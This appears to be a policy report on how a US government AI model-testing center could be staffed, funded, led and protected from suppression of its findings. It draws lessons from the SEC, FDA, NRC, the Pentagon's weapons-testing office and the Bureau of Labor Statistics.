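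A tester may go easy on a future employer, but tough testing may also make her more employable. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, examined the same question by tracking more than 300 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Those who later joined private law firms had on average been more aggressive in enforcement, though there were some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington. A weak test at the center could go unnoticed because its findings are now secret, whereas SEC lawyers win or lose in open court.

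### Whether the powers work

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is a popular model for technical hiring. Since the late 1990s, Congress has let it hire a limited number of outside scientists and engineers without the usual competitive process. It can pay them more and appoint them for up to four years, with a possible two-year extension. Its programme managers usually leave after three to five years, so the agency keeps bringing in people with recent knowledge.

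However, DARPA was already famous before it had this authority, having funded the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, in the 1960s. Its managers also choose research projects and have large budgets to fund them, which would attract ambitious scientists even at an ordinary salary. DARPA's record shows that a government agency can run on short appointments, but not how many good people it would have lost without the special authority.

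Pay reform at the SEC comes closer to testing the effect of money alone. Congress freed the main bank regulators from the General Schedule, the standard federal pay scale, in 1989, and the SEC then had to compete for staff with them as well as with Wall Street. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2001 that about a third of the SEC's staff had left between 1998 and 2000. Turnover among its lawyers, accountants and examiners was around twice that of comparable staff elsewhere in the government. Congress let the SEC set its own pay in January 2002, and turnover fell.

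The SEC's pay reform probably helped retention, but the dot-com boom had ended by then and private employers were hiring fewer people. The accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom also brought the agency more money and public attention. Better retention didn't guarantee competence, since SEC staff kept missing Bernard Madoff's fraud until it collapsed in 2008. In 2013, more than a decade after the pay rise, GAO found low morale and distrust of management at the SEC.

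Agencies exempt from OPM's rules don't necessarily hire faster. GAO has had its own personnel system since 1980, yet its Office of Inspector General found that GAO took about 103 days to fill its most important jobs in fiscal year 2024. OPM's target for agencies that follow its rules is more than three weeks shorter.

Tech Force has had mixed results. OPM announced in early June 2026 that the scheme had hired about 200 people for more than 20 agencies, but Defense One had reported 10 hires days earlier. The counts may differ because some recruits had accepted offers but not started, or because Defense One was writing about cyber staff. OPM said only one recruit had come directly from a partner company, and that figure may matter more for AI testing than the total.

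Agencies also leave existing powers unused. In 2024, about a quarter of hiring managers did not know which hiring exemptions they could use. Larger recruitment bonuses needed a waiver from OPM, which had granted only 15 since 2008. A skilled recruiter might therefore help the center more than a new exemption. The AI Talent Act, a December 2025 bill, would create specialist recruiting teams and let agencies share lists of qualified candidates. The summary from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan* (2025), mentions no change to pay.

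None of these powers can close the pay gap with industry for senior researchers. But an agency can attract people without matching a developer's offer, as UK AISI has done. Its top advertised technical salary is about $193,000, slightly less than the ordinary American ceiling, although London salaries are generally lower than San Francisco's. Higher American pay would probably help most in recruiting people who want the job but can't afford to take it, such as those with children or large debts.

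### Taking experts from partner agencies

Special salaries for AI experts can create resentment. The center might pay a new evaluator $400,000 while a NIST scientist with twenty years' experience earns $197,200, and the evaluator may need that scientist's help to tell whether a test measures what it is meant to. A separate senior research grade with published criteria would make the pay gap easier to accept than privately negotiated salaries would.

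Other agencies may also lose people. OPM has struggled to compete with agencies such as Homeland Security that have special pay systems for cyber staff, according to NIST's *OPM unveils new toolkit for agencies to hire cyber talent*. Kupor's guidance expressly allows agencies to use critical pay to recruit from one another. The center could hire a weapons scientist from the Energy Department this way and gain a good tester, but the government would have no more experts than before. Her former laboratory might then be less willing to lend the center anyone else.

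### Surge rosters and outside laboratories

The Institute for Law & AI argues that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be too expensive. At $986,000 each, even 100 specialists would cost nearly ten times the center's appropriation. The institute proposes a reserve corps of experts who keep their ordinary jobs, get security clearances in advance and train together. In a crisis, the government would call them up briefly, with pay and job protection similar to a military reservist's. It could also keep contractors on retainer.

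A roster of reservists would cost less because the government would pay full salaries only during a call-up. The institute acknowledges several obstacles. A Secret clearance takes several months, and a Top Secret one with access to special compartments can take more than a year, so the vetting has to happen before a crisis. Many AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get a clearance. Reservists from developers would still own shares, and selling them for a month's work makes little sense. Their employers might also refuse to release them when they were most needed. OpenAI, for example, presumably wanted to keep its own security researchers during the Hugging Face attack.

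Commerce could instead sponsor a research laboratory outside the civil service, as the Federation of American Scientists suggests. A contractor would run it with federal money, exempt from the General Schedule pay scale and most government hiring rules. Setting one up takes about 18 months, and it would still need funding for salaries. The federation points to one such laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and a budget of $130 million. That is about $186,000 per person for salaries and all other costs, so the example doesn't show that this kind of laboratory can match a frontier developer's pay.

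A roster of reservists is better suited to emergencies than to routine testing. Developers release frontier models throughout the year, and each model needs testers who know how the last one behaved and can keep the hidden test questions up to date. Reservists could help the center investigate a sudden attack, but permanent staff would have to build the tests and maintain the computers that the reservists use.

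## Where can the money come from, and who controls it?

The US center could in principle pay an evaluator $400,000, but it does not set its own budget. Each year Congress sets a ceiling for the center within a larger sum for NIST. The Commerce Department and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) then influence how much of that money the center receives, and when. The ceiling for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) was $10 million, which would pay for about 20 evaluators with modest computing and very little secure space.

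### From request to spending

Congress normally funds a programme in two steps. An authorization permits the programme and suggests a sum, but only an appropriation provides the money. The center has no authorization of its own, but Congress has funded it through NIST's general research account.

Work on an appropriation begins long before the year it covers. NIST sends a request to the Commerce Department, Commerce sends its own version to OMB, and OMB can change it again before the president sends it to Congress. *NIST Budget Update*, by two NIST officials (Gates and Szakal, 2026), describes these stages as of June 2026, when NIST was already preparing for fiscal 2028. The center's director therefore has to guess the cost of testing models that developers may not have started to train, and persuade NIST, Commerce and OMB before Congress sees the figure.

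Committees in the House and Senate then write separate bills and settle the differences, often late. President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 act for Commerce on 23 January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. That was almost four months into the fiscal year, after a 43-day government shutdown and a continuing resolution, a stopgap act that generally keeps agencies' funding near the previous year's level and bars new programmes.

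Even after the president signs a spending bill, OMB must "apportion" the money, releasing it by quarter or by project, before agencies can spend it. An agency that spends more than OMB has released breaks the law. Commerce then divides its share among its agencies, and NIST's director divides NIST's share among the laboratories and the center.

OMB can slow a program by releasing money in small amounts or attaching conditions. A president who wants to cancel an appropriation is supposed to ask Congress, and can withhold the money for 45 days of session while Congress considers the request. In August 2025 the administration asked to cancel $4.9 billion of foreign aid so late that the fiscal year would end before the 45 days did. The Supreme Court let it keep withholding about $4 billion while a lawsuit over the money continued. Nothing public suggests that OMB has held back the center's money,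 and the president has asked Congress to increase it. But the center would have little protection from these tactics if its findings embarrassed a president.

Commerce and NIST can also redirect funds without a vote in Congress. Moving money within one account is called reprogramming. Commerce's annual funding acts have usually required it to notify the appropriations committees when a change exceeds $500,000 or 10% of a programme, whichever is less. Moving money between accounts is called a transfer and must be authorised by law. The same acts have usually authorised transfers within limits.

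The department also charges its agencies for shared services. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* adds $5.6 million for these charges in 2027, the largest cost increase in its research account. The increase is spread across all of NIST, but it is more than half the size of the center's appropriation.

### "Up to" $10 million

The center does not have its own line in the 2026 appropriations act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill* quotes the statement explaining the act, in which appropriators directed "no less than $55,000,000" to NIST's AI research and measurement and "up to $10,000,000" to expanding that work through the center. Because "up to" sets only a maximum, NIST could give the center $6 million, or nothing, and still comply with that wording. If Congress gave the center its own line, NIST could not lawfully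 spend that money on another laboratory without going through the procedures for moving funds.

The statement also has limited legal force. Section 4 of the act, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), gives it the same effect on the allocation of funds as a joint statement by House and Senate negotiators. In *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), the Supreme Court held that when Congress appropriates a lump sum, the committees' explanations of how to spend it do not legally bind the agency. Agencies usually follow them anyway because the same committees write next year's bill.

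The $55 million is for all of NIST's AI work, and the center's share is at most $10 million. U.S. House members (2026) described this split correctly when they asked the appropriators for more money that spring. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, a post on the blog of the vendor Granted AI, wrongly claims that the center received the full $55 million, its largest allocation ever. FedScoop reports that the center had received $10 million in each of the two previous years, so its share was not a record increase.

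NIST's 2027 request gives the center a base of $11 million rather than $10 million, probably because it includes a $0.95 million adjustment for inflation. Adding the requested increase of $16.05 million to an adjusted base of $10.95 million gives the request's total of $27 million. Gates and Szakal's slides put the total at $28 million, apparently because they count the adjustment twice.

The center also has its loan from the Technology Modernization Fund. In 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the fund, announced $13.8 million for the Energy and Commerce departments (*Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance*). The trade news site MeriTalk put the AI Safety Institute's share at $10 million.

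Transformer counts half of this sum in its $15 million for 2026, but NIST's accounts make the timing less certain. They show $4.3 million from GSA for "IT modernization" in fiscal 2025 and nothing in 2026. If that entry is the loan, the center may have saved some of it for 2026, but the remaining $5.7 million does not appear in either year. It is safer to treat $15 million as an upper estimate.

A separate budget line would protect the center from a parent agency that wanted to spend the money elsewhere, but it would also be easier for an opponent to find and cut. Sharing NIST's budget has sometimes helped the center. Congress mostly ignored the president's proposed cuts to science for 2026, as FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported, but it still reduced NIST's laboratory funding by $13.25 million. NIST's total rose anyway, mostly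 because of projects that members of Congress added and partly because of an extra $40.2 million for its buildings. Gates and Szakal's *NIST Budget Update* of March 2026 explains that NIST protected AI and a few other priorities from the laboratory cut and spread it over everything else.

### The undecided 2027 budget

The president's fiscal 2027 request would more than double the center's funding, to $27 million, and add 34 posts. No other NIST programme would get an increase. NIST's total budget would fall from $1.85 billion to $854 million, though projects added by Congress account for $663 million of that drop. Funding for its biotechnology work would fall by 35%. The center could therefore hire more people to test models for biological risks while the NIST biologists who might help them lost contracts and equipment.

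NIST promised Congress that it would publish reports on frontier models. It expected to publish eight in 2027 with the extra money and four without it. Unless the administration lifts its reported halt on publication, the center could receive all the extra money and still miss the only target attached to it.

Congress had not made a final decision by early December. The House appropriators' version would give NIST's laboratories $725.4 million, slightly less than the president requested, so NIST would have to take any increase for the center from other research. The summary that Gates and Szakal presented gives no separate figure for the center. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST in general terms. The bill it accompanies was still a draft on 12 November, according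 to the committee's copy (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

Congress had passed none of the regular appropriations bills for fiscal year 2027 when the year began on 1 October (The Vanguard USA's *Senate MilCon Bill Funds Full $28.6B Construction Request* (2026), drawing on Congressional Research Service work). The government is running on a continuing resolution that expires on 11 December (The Vanguard USA's *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026)). Until Congress acts, the center can expect roughly its 2026 rate of funding and cannot count on the 34 posts.

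Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor of the House bill on the center, thinks it needs closer to $100 million a year. But Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* reports that he withdrew an amendment to authorize that sum because he accepted that nobody yet knew the right figure.

### What $10 million buys

The table shows one way to spend $10 million in a year. The salaries come from NIST's 2027 request, and benefits are 37% of pay, as in that request. The other figures are illustrative assumptions. GPUs are the specialised chips that run AI models.

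| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 evaluators | Ten at $143,913 and ten at $169,279, plus 37% for benefits | $4.29 million |
| 5 managers and support staff | Two at $143,913 and three at $77,771, plus 37% | $0.71 million |
| Overheads, travel and training | 10% of the budget | $1.00 million |
| Computing | 128 rented GPUs at $3 an hour each, all year | $3.36 million |
| Secure room | 600 square feet, fitted out at $1,000 a square foot | $0.60 million |
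| **Total** | | **$9.96 million** |

At 100 square feet per person, the secure room holds six people. Its cost is mostly one-off, so the center would have about $0.6 million more to spend the following year. The rented GPUs are a bigger limitation because they would sit in a commercial data center, which is usually unsuitable for classified questions about weapons or a developer's unreleased model. For tests involving either, the center would have to use the developer's own computers or borrow a secure system from the Energy Department.

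The result is sensitive to prices. If GPUs cost $6 an hour, the center could afford only half as many. Paying the ten senior evaluators $253,100, the standard maximum for critical pay, would add $0.84 million before benefits, more than the secure room costs. The table includes nothing for outside contractors, such as a laboratory that checks whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work.

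NIST plans to buy more of that kind of help. Pay and benefits account for only $5.1 million of the $16.05 million increase it requested. Another $3 million is for research contracts, and most of the rest is for other services, equipment, communications and utilities. NIST counts the 34 posts as 25 full-time staff because it expects some to be vacant for part of the year. The increase therefore works out to about $642,000 per full-time staff member. At that rate, $10 million would support about 16 people.

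### Testing the larger estimate

The Federation of American Scientists memo proposes a much larger center with 80 to 150 technical staff. It estimates that the center would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and then $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

The annual estimate of roughly $0.84 million to $1.03 million per technical employee looks reasonable. UK AISI spends about $88 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, which is at most about $0.88 million each.

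NIST's request provides another check on the memo's estimate. At the midpoints of the memo's staffing ranges, researchers and security testers make up about three quarters of the workforce, so 80 to 150 technical staff would mean 107 to 200 people in all. At $642,000 per person, the center would cost $69 million to $128 million. Raising the pay of 150 technical staff to the critical-pay maximum would add about $20 million with benefits, bringing the higher figure close to the memo's. But this check assumes that contract and equipment costs would grow in proportion to staff, and some of them would probably grow more slowly.

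The set-up estimate is harder to defend. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 GPUs would be enough. If each cost $50,000, including its share of servers and networking, even 512 would cost about $26 million. Most of the money would therefore go on the building and its security.

The memo calls for a facility that meets Security Level 5, the highest level in a RAND report on protecting AI models and one meant to withstand the most capable foreign intelligence services. It also says that existing data centres and AI developers fall short of this level, and that reaching it will take new research. Since nobody has built such a facility, its cost could easily fall outside the memo's range.

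The center could avoid much of this cost at first by using the Energy Department's classified computers, as the memo also proposes. But it would then depend on the department for its most sensitive tests, and would have no power to move them up the queue if the department needed the machines for weapons work.

### Charging the developers

Developers, rather than taxpayers, could pay for testing, as nuclear operators, drug companies and banks pay for their own supervision. The center would need permission from Congress to keep the fees, because money that an agency collects otherwise goes to the Treasury.

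The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers nearly all of its budget from the industry. Each operating reactor pays an annual fee of about $5 million, and companies pay by the hour when the commission reviews an application. But Congress still decides each year how much the commission may spend, so the fees do more to protect taxpayers than to protect the commission's budget. When the industry shrinks, the remaining reactors have to cover more of the fixed costs, which is partly why Congress limited the annual fee in 2019. Hourly fees are hard on small companies with new designs, and a 2024 law lowered the rate for some of these companies.

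Drug-review fees provide the best evidence on how industry funding affects an agency's speed. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency has accepted deadlines for its decisions. Reviews became much faster. *Industry funding of the FDA* (2005), by Ernst Berndt, Adrian Gottschalk and colleagues, attributed a substantial part of the speedup to the fee laws and found no significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons.

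However, it may not matter who pays. In *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), Daniel Carpenter, Michael Chernew and colleagues found that more staff shortened drug reviews whether the money came from companies or taxpayers. An ordinary appropriation, if Congress provided it, could therefore speed up the center's work as much as money from companies.

The deadlines that came with the fees may have done some harm. Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than drugs approved at other times to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, but a 2012 study by Carpenter and others, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found a similar pattern. AI testers who had promised a developer an answer in 30 days might also feel pressure to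 rush as the deadline approached. A fee doesn't have to come with a deadline, but companies that pay will probably ask for one. The FDA negotiates its goals with the industry every five years, before Congress renews the fees.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is funded by fees that it sets and collects without an annual appropriation, so it keeps working during a government shutdown. But its income depends on particular banks, which can often switch to another supervisor by changing their charter and stop paying it fees.

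*Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, a working paper by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, found that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid them more in fees. It based this on jumps in the rate at which fees rise with a bank's size. The Office of Thrift Supervision was an extreme case. Senate investigators reported that Washington Mutual supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue. In 2008 Washington Mutual became the largest bank failure in American history. Congress later abolished the office, though funding was not its only weakness.

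Funding for AI testing would be even more concentrated. If the five major American developers shared an $88 million budget equally, each would pay $17.6 million, and losing one would cost the center a fifth of its income. A fee for voluntary tests would also penalize developers for volunteering. It would be better to charge every developer above a certain size by a fixed formula, whether or not it submitted a model, and have Congress appropriate the proceeds. Developers could no longer threaten to take their money elsewhere, though Congress could still cut the budget. Under the September accord, by contrast, each company chooses and pays its own auditor, which is closer to the arrangement that failed with Washington Mutual.

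### Five ways to affect another agency's budget

All these sources would pay for the center's own work. Influence over a partner's money comes in several strengths.

| Lever | What the coordinator can do | What the agency can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Comment on the agency's request before it reaches OMB | Ignore the comment |
| Certification | Declare the request adequate or inadequate | Defend its figure to OMB or the president |
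| Consolidated request | Combine several agencies' requests into one and choose the amounts | Appeal to OMB or lobby Congress |
| Transfer | Move money between agencies after Congress has appropriated it | Object, if the law gives it or the committees a say |
| Veto over spending | Refuse approval for a contract or project | Drop the project, or describe it as something else |

Suppose an Energy Department laboratory asks for $4 million to test AI models for knowledge of nuclear weapons, and the center thinks the work needs $6 million. If the center can only advise, the department may disregard its view. The power to certify budgets, which the White House drug-policy office has for drug programs, would let the center declare the $4 million inadequate. The department would then have to explain itself to OMB, but OMB could still side with the department.

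A consolidated request is stronger because the center would write the $6 million into the budget itself, as the director of national intelligence can do with the main intelligence budget. The laboratory would then have to argue for the lower figure, which few laboratories would do because it means asking for less money. The programme that loses $2 million to pay for the increase is a harder case, because its managers would probably complain to friendly members of Congress.

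Advice, certification and a consolidated request mainly affect a future year's budget, so none would help if a developer offered a dangerous new model for testing next month. A transfer could provide money within the year, but the laboratory might still refuse to release the scientists. A veto also works quickly, and chief information officers already have one over their departments' computing contracts. It can stop an agency from buying a poor or duplicate test but can't make the agency pay for a good one.

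To use any of the five levers, the coordinator also has to identify what agencies spend on AI testing. An agency may pay for AI testing from a larger cyber or weapons programme, and some of those budgets are classified. Someone with the right clearance would have to go through them every year and know enough about testing to challenge the figures. In a center of 25 people, that would probably be one of the evaluators.

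## Who appoints and dismisses the head, and who decides what is published?

The rules for appointing and dismissing a head are only part of what keeps an evaluator's findings honest and public. President Trump dismissed the head of the federal labour statistics agency in August 2025, yet the agency went on publishing figures that embarrassed him. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office lost three quarters of its civilian posts that year, even though it kept all its legal guarantees of independence. Appointment and dismissal rules have also become harder to write in the United States, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president may fire the heads of a major regulator at will.

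### Choosing the head

No statute sets out how to choose the head of the US center or of UK AISI. A legislature writing one would have four main options.

| Who appoints | Existing example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A minister or department head | The US center's director | Quick, and can turn on technical skill | The minister, or the president, can reverse it just as quickly |
| The president, with the Senate's consent | The Pentagon's director of operational testing | A public hearing, and more standing with other agencies | Long vacancies under acting heads |
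| A minister, with a veto for a parliamentary committee | The chair of Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility | Legislators can block a dismissal as well as an appointment | In the US, the Constitution rules out the veto over dismissals |
| A board | The director of a contractor-run federal laboratory | Distance from ministers | Whoever picks the board gains the influence |

Senate confirmation might help the center's director deal with the NSA, whose director the Senate also confirms. But confirmation can take many months. An acting head can usually serve for 210 days, or longer while the Senate considers a nominee. An acting head who wants the permanent job has a reason not to annoy the president.

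A director's fixed five-year term would last beyond a presidential election. The term alone would give the director little security, because American courts treat a term as a maximum unless the law also limits dismissal. Congress could also require experience in designing technical tests, which would exclude loyalists without it. But if the requirement were too narrow, most of the eligible people might work for AI developers and own shares in them.

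### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves open

Removal protection is a legal rule that an official may be dismissed only for stated causes. For more than a century, a president could remove the five members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired two of them, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025 without alleging any of these. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three.

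In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one president, and that voters can hold him responsible for the officials who use it to enforce the law only if he can dismiss them. The majority held that the Federal Trade Commission uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes companies to court. The ruling overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had protected the same commission's members from dismissal without cause. The dissenters objected that the ruling unsettled more than a century of law and practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

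An AI regulator that could forbid a model's release would almost certainly fall under this ruling. So the more power Congress gives a body over developers, the less it can protect the body's head from dismissal.

The law is less clear for a body that only tests and reports. The Supreme Court accepted that not every office Congress creates holds executive power, and pointed to an earlier decision about powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The US center writes no rules and fines nobody, but it advises the administration from inside the Commerce Department, whereas the earlier decision was about work that helps Congress legislate. A court could easily conclude that the president must control the center.

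Congress would take less legal risk by putting an evaluator in the legislative branch, alongside its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and the president alone can't dismiss him. An evaluator in that branch could test models, audit other testers and publish its findings, but it couldn't block a model's release. It would need developers' consent or a law giving it access to the models.

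An AI body probably can't use the exception made for the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), the Court ruled narrowly that the administration had failed to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service adds that the Court relied on the bank's distinct historical tradition, which no new evaluator can claim.

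The more promising route is to place the director lower in the hierarchy. American law distinguishes principal officers, who answer to the president, from inferior officers, who hold significant legal authority but report to someone below the president. Ordinary employees have no such authority. In 1886 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by department heads, and *Slaughter* did not expressly change that.

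In July 2026, a district judge relied on the 1886 ruling in the case of Mary Comans, the dismissed finance chief of the federal disaster agency, as *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) explains. Comans had supervised about 450 people and a budget of roughly $45 billion, but the judge doubted that she was an officer and held that Congress could protect her from dismissal either way. Officer status depends on whether a law or regulation gives the official decisions to make, so even a senior official may be an employee. A center director who runs tests and advises the Commerce Secretary might well count as one.

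A dismissed director might win such a case and get her job back, but it could take years, and by then the models she had been testing would be obsolete. Federal employees normally appeal to the Merit Systems Protection Board, but the president can now fire its members at will. According to Baker and colleagues, its two remaining members have held that they cannot hear a case when an agency invokes the Constitution to dismiss someone it classes as an inferior officer. The courts have been more sympathetic so far. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman ruled that dismissals of this kind violate civil-service law and the separation of powers (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). A federal appeals court was due to consider the firing of two immigration judges that autumn (CBS News, *Trump's firings of federal officials set stage for next test*, 2026).

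Congress can also require a president to explain a dismissal. That makes a dismissal politically harder, but the rule is weak if breaking it has no consequences. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A judge found that Trump had broken the law but didn't reinstate them, because he could then give notice and fire them again.

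Procedural rules are legally safer. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general rules on how agencies carry out their work. The Service suggests Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a board acts, though either requirement could stop an evaluator from acting when a dangerous model appears. A deadline for publishing test results is probably also a procedural rule, and it wouldn't restrict the president's power to dismiss anyone.

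### Working close to the chief executive

How closely the evaluator should work with the president or prime minister is a separate choice. The best argument for working closely is that the leader's office makes the decisions, as the dispute over Mythos showed. A chemist's warning that has to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department may reach the president late or not at all. Other agencies also respond faster to a request that seems to come from the president, and the president's staff can speak up for the evaluator when the budget office divides up the money.

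However, the person who receives a warning first can also suppress it. If a president has praised the company or promised voters an economic boom, his staff can protect him by delaying a report, softening its summary or no longer asking for tests. The Associated Press reports that critics fear the center's findings could change in deference to the technology industry. Evaluators might shift their findings without being ordered to if they learned which results their superiors welcomed.

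Richard Nixon's science advisers had enough access to give him unwelcome advice, but the White House could keep that advice secret. In 1969, Richard Garwin, a physicist on the President's Science Advisory Committee, led a review that advised against a supersonic passenger plane that Nixon wanted to fund. Nixon went ahead anyway, and the White House kept the report secret. Congress cut off the money in March 1971, after Garwin had testified against the plane, and the report came out that August only after a lawsuit. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973. Some parts of the White House could keep such a report secret more easily today, because the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover staff whose only job is to advise and assist the president.

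Good evidence for closeness to the chief executive would be a finding that went against his interests, changed his decision anyway and was then made public. Burnham's request that UK AISI publish its letter about self-improving systems comes fairly close to this, although publication also helped him explain a policy he had already chosen. Evidence against closeness would include bad results being published later than good ones, conclusions becoming milder after a White House review, or evaluators resigning over edits to their work.

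The halt to the US center's publications is ambiguous evidence. It came after the White House reportedly began helping to manage the center, but before staff described reporting informally to the White House. The center was then still several levels down in the Commerce Department, but that position didn't prevent the halt.

### The Pentagon's weapons testers

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) checks whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. The Pentagon usually wants the weapons to pass, so the office is in a similar position to an AI evaluator whose government wants its country's developers to win. Congress created the office in 1983, with a Senate vote of 91 to 5, after rifles had malfunctioned in Vietnam and a new anti-aircraft gun had failed its tests.

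Its statute includes much of what a designer might want. The Senate must confirm the director, whom the president is supposed to choose for fitness alone, without regard to party. The president can dismiss the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. The director can advise the defense secretary without anyone else's clearance, is entitled to see the department's test data, and sends an annual report to the secretary and Congress at the same time. A major weapon can't normally enter full production until the director has reported on its tests. The law also calls for "sufficient" professional staff.

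Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025, when it had only an acting director. He argued that it did redundant work beyond what the law required and slowed weapons delivery, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. Robert Behler, who ran the office in Trump's first term, told USNI News that about 30 people could not do everything the law required, and singled out the annual report, which ran to 498 pages for 2024, according to CBS News.

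GAO then audited the effects and presented its full findings in slides attached to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Many of them are quoted in a critical letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). Civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of weapons programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, so the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to almost six. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

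Part of the damage came from Hegseth's decision to end the office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that managed its test data. Staff had no access to the central data store for about two months. He also abolished senior civilian posts that had put the testers on a more equal footing with the military leaders of weapons programmes. An AI evaluator could lose influence in the same way if a department kept its director but downgraded everyone below.

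The office was already struggling to cover weapons that the services develop through a fast-track route. It received $10.6 million for this in fiscal 2024, but by February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 such programmes, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Its staff warned that the services could use fast-track routes to avoid testing. Similarly, if a law required tests only for new AI models, a developer could avoid them by calling a major new model an update.

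So far there is evidence of weaker oversight, but GAO has not shown that a defective weapon reached troops because of the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes the auditors' concern about "undocumented shortfalls", which are by nature hard to count. The cuts don't fully explain the shorter oversight list, which GAO attributes to several factors. The watchdog group POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* counts 99 dropped programmes, slightly more than GAO's figures imply, and says they included testing of the Army's new rifle.

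By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had also disappeared from its website. The lawmakers argue in their letter that Congress has always intended the public to see them. But the sentence they quote from the law only requires the director to submit an unclassified version to Congress, so a department could comply without posting the reports online.

Congress has tried to repair some of this. The defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. A letter from Senator Warren's office says GAO's audit shows that this requirement was not met, but the secretary makes the request and can argue that a smaller office is enough. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Moore, 2026), proposed by a Republican congressman, would give the office permanent authority to hire scientists and engineers directly, though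 the cuts left it few posts to fill. For an AI evaluator, a statutory minimum number of technical staff would be harder to dispute than a word such as "sufficient".

### The labour statistics commissioner

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the monthly American jobs figures. On 1 August 2025 it reported weak hiring in July and cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Within hours, President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, and claimed without evidence that she had rigged the figures. The Senate had confirmed her by 86 votes to 8 for a four-year term, but the law let the president remove her sooner.

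The bureau continued to publish bad news after her dismissal. The next report came out on schedule in September, under an acting commissioner from the career staff, and showed only 22,000 new jobs in August and a net loss in June. Days later the bureau estimated that the economy had created 911,000 fewer jobs in the year to March than previously reported. Trump nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist who had suggested suspending the monthly report, but the White House withdrew the nomination.

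The bureau's routine probably protected the figures better than the commissioner's term protected her from dismissal. The bureau announces release dates well in advance, so a delay is obvious. Career staff calculate the estimates by a published method before the commissioner sees them. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same job in his first term, made this point when he called the dismissal groundless.

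An AI evaluator could copy the bureau's scheduled release dates and keep its director out of the calculations, but its results would be easier to manipulate than the bureau's. Economists can compare the jobs figures with private payroll data and unemployment claims. A test of an unreleased model may have no public equivalent, and evaluators have to keep changing their methods as models improve. The bureau's record also doesn't rule out subtler effects, such as analysts becoming more cautious. Its routine didn't protect its resources either, and it stopped collecting prices in several cities in 2025 as staff numbers fell.

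### Protecting the findings

Requiring the evaluator to publish by a set date would be the most direct way to limit suppression of its findings. Congress could, for example, require a summary within 60 days of a model's release, covering the tests performed, the main results and any serious disagreement about them. Federal employees can face prosecution for disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, so the statute should expressly authorise the summary. The developer could have ten days to mark passages that would reveal how it built the model, and the evaluator would then decide what to remove and explain why.

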